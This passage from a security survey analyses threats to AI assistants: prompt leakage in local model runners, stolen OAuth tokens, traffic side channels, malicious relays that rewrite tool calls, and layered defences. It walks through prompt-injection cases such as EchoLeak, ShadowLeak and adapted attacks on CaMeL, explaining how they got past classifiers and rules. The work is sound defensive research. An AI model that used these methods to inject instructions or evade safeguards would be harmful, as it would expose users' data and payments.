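Running a model on one's own computer removes the relay and the outside provider, but other programs on the same machine remain. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running local models. They put a unique random marker in each prompt, then searched for it in files, in memory and in data that other users of the same server could obtain.

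With its default settings, LM Studio wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, where the researchers could still read them days later. Any program running under the same user account could also read them. After the researchers turned off one setting and restarted LM Studio, they found no further copies of prompts in its files. With Ollama's default settings, they found no copies in its files.

Prompts also stayed in memory after the model had answered. Twelve people's sessions ran one after another on a single server, and prompts from 11 of them were still recoverable at the end. The software makes many copies of a prompt while processing it and does not erase them all. Changing the software to clear some of the memory holding these copies reduced the recovered text by 69%, but the same number of people remained exposed. Moving part of the model's work to a graphics processor did not prevent the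 exposure, because the copies arise in the software that prepares the prompt. After shutting the server down, the researchers found no prompt markers in the memory they examined, so restarting it between users should help.

The clearest failure was in llama.cpp's feature for saving conversations. A client with a valid key restored another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials, and the model then repeated the other client's secret in 126 of them. The server checked that the client had a valid key but not that the conversation belonged to that client, so the remedy is to add an ownership check.

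None of this requires hostile text. If an assistant has processed a year of invoices through a local model, a program that reads the log can learn who the suppliers are and how much they charge, without changing how the assistant handles its next request. The experiments assumed an intact operating system, so an attacker with administrator access could do more than the experiments showed.

### Stolen tokens used directly against a service

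In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where companies keep sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

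The thieves contacted Salesforce directly with tokens that Salesforce accepted as valid, so they did not need to deceive Drift's model. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google disclosed that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

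Short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have prevented this, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which they could use to get new access tokens. Binding tokens to keys that cannot leave secure hardware would have made copied tokens useless, unless the thieves could also run programs on the machines that held the keys. Narrower permissions would have reduced what each token could export. The thieves deleted records of their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still look for unusual activity.

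A similar attack affected the hosting company Vercel in 2026. Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise* quotes Vercel's statement that the incident began at Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach some of Vercel's systems. Trend Micro lists it as confirmed that the attacker entered the account with a stolen OAuth token, but treats a later claim that Vercel's data was for sale as unverified. According to Vercel, the attacker accessed stored settings that were not marked as sensitive. Vercel's system for marking secrets seems to have limited the damage, though it was unrelated to AI.

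Thieves also steal tokens from users' computers. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports a warning from the security company Symantec about malware that steals keys and tokens from several coding assistants, including those for Claude and Gemini. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes stolen session tokens that let a thief enter an AI account without logging in. Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, does not prevent this because the token represents a login that the user has already completed. The thief can then read the account's past conversations. The remedy is to end the session and replace the keys.

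### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who watches a network, such as an internet provider, can see the size and timing of encrypted messages but usually cannot read them. Many assistants send their answers a few words at a time, so the size and timing of the messages partly reflect the text.

For their Whisper Leak study of November 2025, Microsoft researchers recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one sensitive topic, money laundering. They estimated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic, the classifiers for many of the models would find between 5% and 20% of those conversations without flagging any others. An observer could therefore reliably identify a few conversations on the topic, although the method doesn't reveal their words.

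After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral began adding random text of varying length to streamed answers, which hides the size of each piece. The study also tested sending several words together and inserting extra messages. Each defence made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped the leak completely. Padding uses more data, and grouping words makes the answer appear less smoothly.

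Ibrahim and colleagues measured a different timing leak, which requires the attacker to send requests to the same server. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. With one of the four models tested, a reply started after 47 milliseconds if the server had already processed the opening text and after 1,150 milliseconds if it had not. An attacker who guesses how someone else's prompt began can therefore check the guess by timing the reply. In the researchers' samples, the two groups of response times did not overlap for any of the models, even over a real internet connection. Giving each client a separate store of saved work would close this leak, but servers would have to repeat some of that work.

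A traffic observer cannot change the invoice payment, and knowing that someone discussed an invoice may be of little use. But exposing the topic of a conversation could matter a great deal to a person asking about an illness or a legal problem.

### A compromised host or model provider

Encryption between the assistant and its model does not protect a prompt from the computers at either end. Confidential computing is meant to reduce this exposure by running a program inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program inside the enclave. A user's software can check the attestation before sending anything private.

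*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies this to relays by putting the part that handles requests and responses inside an enclave, where the user's encrypted connection ends. The relay's operator can still manage accounts but can no longer read or change messages. Anyone can rebuild the program from its public source code and check that the result matches the attestation. Unlike signing by the provider, this design can also prevent a relay from copying secrets, and it needs no change at the provider.

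Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. An enclave running one of the malicious LiteLLM releases could produce a valid attestation of that release. Someone still has to inspect the code and decide which versions to accept. The user also has to trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the keys that sign its attestations.

The enclave also protects data only while the data is inside it. Once a relay inside an enclave forwards an invoice, the model provider can read it. The provider could run its model inside an enclave too, which would limit what its staff could see. An attestation might then show that the expected model was running, but it would not reveal whether someone had tampered with the model during training. It also would not prevent a relay from changing the answer later. Wu and colleagues point out that methods for checking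 that a provider ran a model correctly do not by themselves protect the answer on its way to the user.

A compromised host is harder to deal with, because the user's own computer has to display the prompt and the answer. Malware there can read both once the software has decrypted them. It could also tamper with the component that checks signatures. Luo and colleagues exclude from their threat model both malicious software on the assistant's side and a provider that controls the model's weights. Such a provider could produce a harmful payment call and sign it correctly.

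### Whether these attackers need separate protection

Luo and colleagues argue for separate protection against relays because a model's training affects only what the model writes, and the relay makes its change afterwards. Checks on the assistant's side test whether an action looks harmful, but the problem is that the action did not come from the model. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related argument about local models, calling for explicit guarantees about how long prompts remain in memory, what the software stores and how it separates users.

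One counterargument is that controls which already treat the assistant as compromised cover most of the danger, because an attacker who rewrites a tool call can achieve no more with it than a fully compromised model could. On this view, designers should improve general limits on actions instead of adding a defence for every intermediary.

Others would leave these attackers to ordinary computer security. Stolen tokens, malware and readable log files existed long before language models, and specialists already know how to deal with them. Many papers on assistants take this position in practice by leaving such attackers out of scope.

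The cases support each of these views in part. The table applies controls that already exist to each attacker.

| Attacker | Control that would limit the harm | Control that would not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Relay that changes a payment call | A list of approved accounts, checked after the call leaves the relay | The model's resistance to injection |
| Relay that changes program code | A separate security review, some of the time | Ordinary tests, and rules about which tools the assistant may use |
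| Relay that copies traffic | A vault that keeps service keys out of prompts | Any check on tool calls |
| Local program that reads saved prompts | Turning off logs, or running the model under a separate user account | Any check on tool calls |
| Thief with a copied token | Narrow permissions, hardware-bound keys and revocation | A gateway or policy engine that only the assistant's calls pass through |
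| Traffic observer | Padding by the model provider | All controls inside the assistant |
| Compromised model provider | A list of approved accounts | A check of the provider's signature |

Controls that treat the assistant as compromised work well against altered payments, but only if they act on the call after it leaves the relay. The payment service can do this by checking each call it receives.

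These controls work less well when no precise rule separates a good action from a bad one. Luo and colleagues tested a policy engine on the altered code, and it flagged nothing, because the assistant was supposed to edit code. Their best content detector caught 30% of the altered solutions to the programming problems and 9% of the altered Django fixes. Liu, Shou and colleagues had better results with a rule that allowed only approved websites and software packages. Crosley reports that it blocked every attack in their main test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. However, an attacker who knew about the rule got past it every time.

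CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, has a less obvious weakness: it trusts the plan that its privileged model writes from the user's request. If that plan arrives through a relay, the relay can change it, and CaMeL then enforces the wrong plan. Luo and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Opus 4.6 on a standard set of simulated tasks. Without a defence, the relay redirected the assistant 74.6% of the time. CaMeL reduced this to 14.5%, but after the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded 50.1% of the time. With signatures, the success rate was zero. The assistant completed 80.9% of its tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack, so a relay could still disrupt some of the work.

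*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) clearly states the assumptions behind this kind of control. Its proposed design guarantees that every action has a verified authorization if every route to an action has a correct check, nobody has compromised the keys, and the action carried out is identical to the one checked. The Drift thieves had valid tokens and used a route that did not pass through the assistant, so a policy engine in front of Drift's model could have worked perfectly without stopping the theft.

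The argument that existing controls are enough is weakest on secrecy. Those controls examine actions, and an attacker who only reads does not cause any. In the invoice example, a vault can keep the payment key away from a relay, but the relay still receives the supplier's name, the amount and whatever else the assistant retrieved from the mailbox. Treating the model as compromised does not keep this information secret, because the assistant has to send the invoice to the model to do the task.

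The case for leaving these attackers to ordinary security is strongest for stolen tokens and local files. Responders to the Drift thefts revoked tokens, replaced keys and searched logs, as they would have for any connected application. The flaw in llama.cpp was a missing ownership check, a well-known type of programming error. Even sign-c adapts a method that mail servers use to sign email.

Although these methods are familiar, a company's security team cannot apply all of them. Only the model provider can sign a tool call when the model produces it or pad the model's streamed answers. Ordinary network security also doesn't suit relays well, because it mostly tries to keep intruders out of a connection, and the user has deliberately given the relay access. A paper about prompt injection can reasonably leave these problems out, but a provider cannot assume that its customers' security teams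 will deal with them.

Separate protection seems most justified against relays that alter actions no fixed rule can check, and against anyone who can read the messages between the assistant and its model. A new defence is harder to justify for payments to a short list of known suppliers, because the payment service can already refuse any other account.

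## How the layers combine and where gaps remain

Adding a defence helps only if it stops attacks that the existing defences miss. A company can know how often each of its defences fails and still not know how often they all fail together.

### The arithmetic of two layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. For example, a layer that misses 2% of attacks lets 200 out of 10,000 through. If a second layer misses 10% of attacks and is no more likely to miss those 200 than any others, it misses 20 of them, so the pair misses 0.2%.

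However, the weaker layer misses 1,000 of the 10,000 attacks, and these could include all 200 that got past the stronger one. The pair would then miss 2%, no better than the stronger layer alone. A company cannot tell from the separate miss rates how much the failures overlap, because those rates are the same either way. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two layers' failures would raise the pair's miss rate to about 0.6%, three times what it would be if the failures were independent.

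A key unanswered question in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) is whether the layers protecting agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on proposed actions, using 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. 174 rules checked the text of each action for dangerous patterns, and four language models judged the same actions.

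| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Predicted if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, n = ln P / ln g, where P is the measured joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two fully independent layers give n = 2. In the table, the rules and the model come to 2.06, and the two models to 1.32. A pair of models from different companies, OpenAI and DeepSeek, still came to only 1.26 or 1.38, depending on how Yang counted cases that a model referred to a human.

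Whether referrals count as catches can change a layer's apparent quality. One model missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. The actual miss rate depends on how often the people who receive the referrals approve unsafe requests. If they did so as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompt, the combined miss rate would be about 3.5%.

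Improving one layer may also add nothing to the combined defence. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no dangerous action that any group of three models had missed. Testing only the rules would have shown the lower miss rate but not this overlap with the models.

The good result for rules combined with a model calls for some caution because developers had adjusted the rules using most of the same test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from an area they were not written for. Yang's statistical tests found no correlation between the rules and the models in the main data, but they could not establish independence. On another team's collection of risky commands, the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No one adapted attacks to the checks, and an attacker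 who knows the rules can look for an action that none of them matches.

In its July system card, Anthropic claims that the two classifiers in auto mode "fail independently" because one inspects incoming data and the other outgoing actions. This is plausible because the classifiers read different things, unlike Yang's models, which all read the same text. But the published browser results give only the combined success rate, so outsiders cannot check whether it equals the product of the separate rates, as it would if the failures were independent.

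The probes and the model's own resistance seem to overlap, since in the coding tests the probes helped much less with the more resistant Sonnet 5 than with Opus 5.

### Many attempts

The formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to a pair of layers. If the pair misses 0.2% of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts has about a 3% chance of success. If the layers overlap completely and the pair misses 2%, the chance is about 26%.

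The same 0.2% appears in Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the measured success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% rather than 3%. Rounding does not fully explain the difference, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

As with GPT-5.6 Sol, this is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time in 10 scenarios out of 1,000 and never works in the rest. The average success rate is 0.2%, but 15 attempts at each scenario would break only about 1% of them, since repeated successes in an easy scenario count once. A user whose task resembled one of those ten would face a 96% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

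The July computer-use test shows this clustering. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread across about nine scenarios. The success rate in the one vulnerable scenario was about 7.5%, so the average greatly understated the danger there.

Real attackers can also learn from their failures, which may make later attempts more likely to work. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that was instructed not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email. It withstood 6,000 attempts, but he still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were a random sample of future attacks, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to one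 in 2,000. A determined attacker's attempts are not a random sample, so their success rate may be higher.

### Combining rules with model judgement

Díaz and colleagues argue that fixed rules and models make up for each other's weaknesses. Rules give predictable limits that a company can test and audit, while models can assess situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Rules should therefore limit the worst outcome, and models should reduce how often harm occurs within that limit.

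Suppose 100 fraudsters each send a $95 invoice that the spending rule allows. A guard model that caught 90 of the invoices would reduce the loss from $9,500 to $950. If one fraudster asked for $88,000 instead, the rule would block the payment even if the model missed the invoice.

Yang's results give this argument some support, since the rules and models rarely missed the same actions. The support is indirect, because Yang's rules matched patterns in text, whereas Google's rules also depend on amounts, context and earlier actions.

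The two layers can also interact. In Google's design, a model that predicts a plan will end badly may trigger stricter rules. This adds protection as long as the model can only tighten the rules. If it could also relax them, an attacker who manipulated the model would get past both layers at once.

Google also tests both layers continually. Its staff rerun old attacks to check that fixes still work, try variations of known attacks, and invite outside researchers to look for new ones. This testing can find attacks that get past every layer, which testing each layer separately would miss.

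*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies similar reasoning in a four-layer design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. A sandbox separates each agent from the computer it runs on, and a proxy adds credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them. Network rules allow each agent to contact only approved destinations. The prompt layer attaches verified sender details to messages, labels outside text as untrusted and tells the agent not to treat quoted text as commands.

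Maiti calls the prompt layer "the most brittle" of the four because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to read its input. Persuasive text cannot change the sandbox, the proxy or the network rules. If an agent obeyed an injected instruction to steal patient data, the network rules could still stop it from sending the data to an unknown site. But the agent could leak the data through an approved one, such as a messaging service it needs for its work.

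The paper provides little evidence of how well the four layers work together. Its abstract presents the design as deployed, but a later section describes it as the target of a migration. The machines introduced in March 2026 had no credential proxy, none of the planned sandboxing and no list of approved destinations for each agent. They did have written rules from the prompt layer, which Maiti trusts least.

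Maiti's claims about coverage are also inconsistent. In the abstract, Maiti says the design addresses all eleven cases from an earlier study of agent failures, but in the main text claims direct protection for only nine. One of the nine needed no defence because it involved agents helping each other, which leaves eight. Maiti matched defences to cases on paper and does not report testing the complete design against attacks.

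The company also used a tenth component, an AI agent that audited the others. It found 12 exposed credentials in one agent's settings, among other problems, and the four most serious were fixed the same day. But the auditor could log in to all nine machines, so an attacker who took it over could reach every agent. Maiti acknowledges this risk and keeps the record of the auditor's actions where the auditor cannot change it. Ordinary scanning software could do much of this work without being open to prompt injection.

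### How EchoLeak passed several layers

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's emails and documents to answer an employee's questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make it leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, identify three defences that it passed:

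| Layer | Purpose | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Detect hostile instructions in incoming content | Model |
| Link redaction | Remove external links from Copilot's answers | Fixed rule |
| Content security policy | Stop the page from loading material from unapproved sites | Fixed rule |

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

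EchoLeak shows why multiplying average miss rates can mislead. If each layer had stopped 90% of ordinary attacks and failed independently, only 0.1% would have passed all three. But the researchers worked through the layers one by one until they had an email that passed them all. Against attackers who can do this, security depends on whether any such email exists. Combining a model with fixed rules did not prevent the attack, because each rule had its own gap.

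None of the three layers limited what Copilot could read while processing an outsider's email. Reddy and Gujral recommend basing access rules on where content came from and strictly separating outside content from internal documents. One method they suggest is labelling outside text, but this still relies on the model to follow the label. Denying Copilot access to internal files whenever it reads an outside email would be more reliable, but employees could then no longer use it to check whether a supplier's email matched the signed contract.

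Monitoring can have gaps too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a public campaign that used it.

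### Four conditions for a faithful action

Tests of layered defences cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. Qu and colleagues instead try to define what a secure assistant must guarantee. They compare an assistant to a compiler. Just as a compiled program should do exactly what its source code specifies, an assistant's actions should faithfully carry out the user's request. They call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four properties.

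| Property | Requirement | A violation in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action results from an authenticated user's instruction | Text in the invoice makes the assistant forward the user's mail |
| Data-flow integrity | Data goes only where the rules for its source allow | The assistant includes a password from another email in a reply to the supplier |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant hostile text does not change a decision | Self-praise in a quote makes the assistant choose a worse supplier |
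| Tool integrity | A tool does only what it declares | An invoice reader secretly copies files to its author |

Judgement integrity has a formal definition. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data that the assistant must read, and J(q, d) its decision. An attacker adds text δ that does not change the correct answer. The assistant has judgement integrity if, for every such δ,

J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d).

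The assistant must make the same decision with and without the added text. If a supplier writes in its quote that leading experts consider it the best in the field, that claim should not affect a choice based on price and delivery time. Because models can give different answers to the same prompt, a practical test would have to compare many runs with and without the text.

The researchers rated 11 defences on the four properties. A "full" rating means the design provably enforces the property. A "partial" rating means the design has a relevant mechanism, but an attacker may be able to bypass it.

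| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgement | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor and PIA-Detection, which look for injected text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield and DRIFT, which use models to check actions against the user's task | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls with fixed rules | Partial | Guaranteed only where a rule covers the flow | None | None |
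| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No defence fully covers all four properties, and only three cover them all even partially. Combining CaMeL with a sandbox would fill some gaps, because CaMeL protects the choice of tool call and the sandbox restricts what the tool can do. Judgement would still be unprotected. The researchers consider it the hardest property to enforce, because an assistant cannot ignore a quote when its task is to assess that quote.

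CaMeL's full rating for data flow also depends on someone writing rules for each tool, which becomes impractical with thousands of third-party skills.

### Whether the four conditions are enough

Qu and colleagues argue that if all four properties hold, an attacker cannot make the assistant depart from the user's intent. They divide the assistant's work into reasoning about data, constructing a tool call and executing the call. Judgement integrity protects the reasoning, instruction integrity and data-flow integrity protect the construction, and tool integrity protects the execution, so an attacker has no unprotected operation to corrupt.

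The argument depends on this list of operations being complete. A relay can change the account number after the model has written the call and before the tool receives it. Under a literal reading, the altered payment violates instruction integrity because the change did not come from the user. CaMeL would then not deserve its full rating, since a relay redirected it in about half of Luo and colleagues' adapted attacks. If instruction integrity instead covers only hostile text that the assistant reads, which is how the researchers derive it, CaMeL's rating can stand, but the four properties no longer cover every way to corrupt an action. Adding a condition that every message arrives unaltered would close this gap.

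A thief with a stolen token contacts the payment service directly, so the assistant does not reason, construct a call or execute one. All four properties can hold while the thief empties the account. This is consistent with the researchers' claim, which concerns only the assistant's own actions, but it means that an assistant can meet the whole definition while the user's account is unsafe. The same is true of a relay that only copies messages, and of an employee who orders payment of a forged invoice, because that instruction comes from an authenticated user.

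The fraudulent $95 invoice is more troubling because it involves only the outside data that the framework is meant to handle. The user asked for the payment, and the payment tool does what it declares. A data-flow rule could block payments to account numbers taken from emails, but it would also block payment of genuine invoices. Judgement integrity does not help, because it covers only text that is irrelevant to the correct answer, and an account number is relevant.

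The "correct answer" is also ambiguous when a supplier's quote contains a false claim. If it is the answer a fully informed person would give, the claim should not affect the decision, but an assistant that cannot check the claim may be unable to meet this standard. If it is the best answer based on the available text, the assistant can meet the standard and still choose the wrong supplier. Judgement integrity is useful for testing resistance to flattery and other irrelevant pressure, but protection against lies also requires independent information.

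### Separate routes to the same harm

The protection from separate layers multiplies only when an attack has to pass all of them. An attacker who can choose between routes needs only one that works. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) shows this with a model of a healthcare assistant. It scores how easy each step of an attack is, based on the access, complexity, privileges and user involvement required. An attack that needs several steps gets the score of the hardest step, and if the attacker can choose between methods, the score is that of the easiest method.

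They consider five ways to gain control of what reaches the assistant's model. A higher score means an easier attack.

| Method | Original score | Score after adding one defence to each of two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on the user's computer | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Interception of the web session | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Stolen key | 2.07 | 2.07 |
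| Easiest method | 3.89 | 2.84 |

Strong multi-factor authentication lowers the score for a hijacked account from 2.84 to 1.23. On its own, it leaves the overall score at 3.89, because malware is still the easiest method of attack. Adding protection to the user's computer lowers the overall score to 2.84, and misuse by a malicious user then becomes the easiest method. The scores are based on comparable known vulnerabilities, so they rank the methods only roughly and are not probabilities.

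Suppose an injection has a 0.2% chance of causing a fraudulent payment over some period, and a stolen token independently has a 2% chance of causing one. The total risk is about 2.2%. Cutting the injection risk tenfold would reduce the total only to about 2.0%, while halving the risk from stolen tokens would reduce it to about 1.2%. A company should therefore look for the easiest remaining route before adding another layer to one that is already well protected.

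### Coverage by attacker and stage

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compared defences across seven parts of an agent system and four time scales. It found no defence for 7 of the 28 combinations, and the areas with the least research on attacks also had the weakest defences. These counts rely on claimed coverage, so the actual gaps may be larger.

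The table below applies the evidence on individual defences to the four stages of a task. "Prevented" means a control stops the named harm as long as the control's assumptions hold. "Limited" means it makes the harm less likely or less severe. "Not covered" means the controls at that stage do little or nothing against it. The reductions from several "limited" entries in a row do not necessarily multiply, because the controls may fail together.

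The table treats signatures on tool calls as a condition because major providers do not seem to offer them yet. It leaves out Ganesan's unfinished design for hardware-bound keys. The traffic observer's row lists no protection because the main defence, padding by the model provider, works on the connection between the assistant and its model, which is outside all four stages.

| Attacker and harm | Request | Integration | Credential | Outcome |
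|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user orders payment of a forged invoice | Limited: the model refuses some harmful requests | Not covered | Not covered: the login is genuine | Limited: spending caps and a second approver |
| Content attacker redirects a payment | Limited: training and screening | Limited: fewer tools for each task | Not covered: the assistant's credential is valid | Prevented if the account is not on a protected approved list; otherwise limited |
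| Content attacker seeks another customer's data | Limited: training and screening | Limited: fewer tools for each task | Prevented: access follows the user's login | Limited: checks on where data goes |
| Hostile integration returns a false account number or copies data | Not covered | Limited: review, pinning and sandboxing | Limited: its access token works on only one server | Limited: an approved list can catch the false number but not the copying |
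| Credential thief contacts the service directly | Not covered | Not covered | Limited: narrow permissions, expiry and revocation | Limited: only the service's own checks apply |
| Relay operator changes a payment call | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Prevented if the provider signs the call; otherwise limited by an approved list |
| Relay operator copies messages | Not covered | Not covered | Limited: a vault keeps service keys out of prompts | Not covered |
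| Traffic observer infers the topic of a conversation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hostile code on the same machine reads prompts or steals a credential | Limited: turning off prompt logs | Not covered | Limited: keeping service credentials on another machine | Limited: the payment service can check the account |
| Compromised supplier sends out a malicious connector update | Not covered | Limited: pinning and sandboxing | Limited: narrow permissions | Limited: an approved list can stop some payments but not hidden copying |
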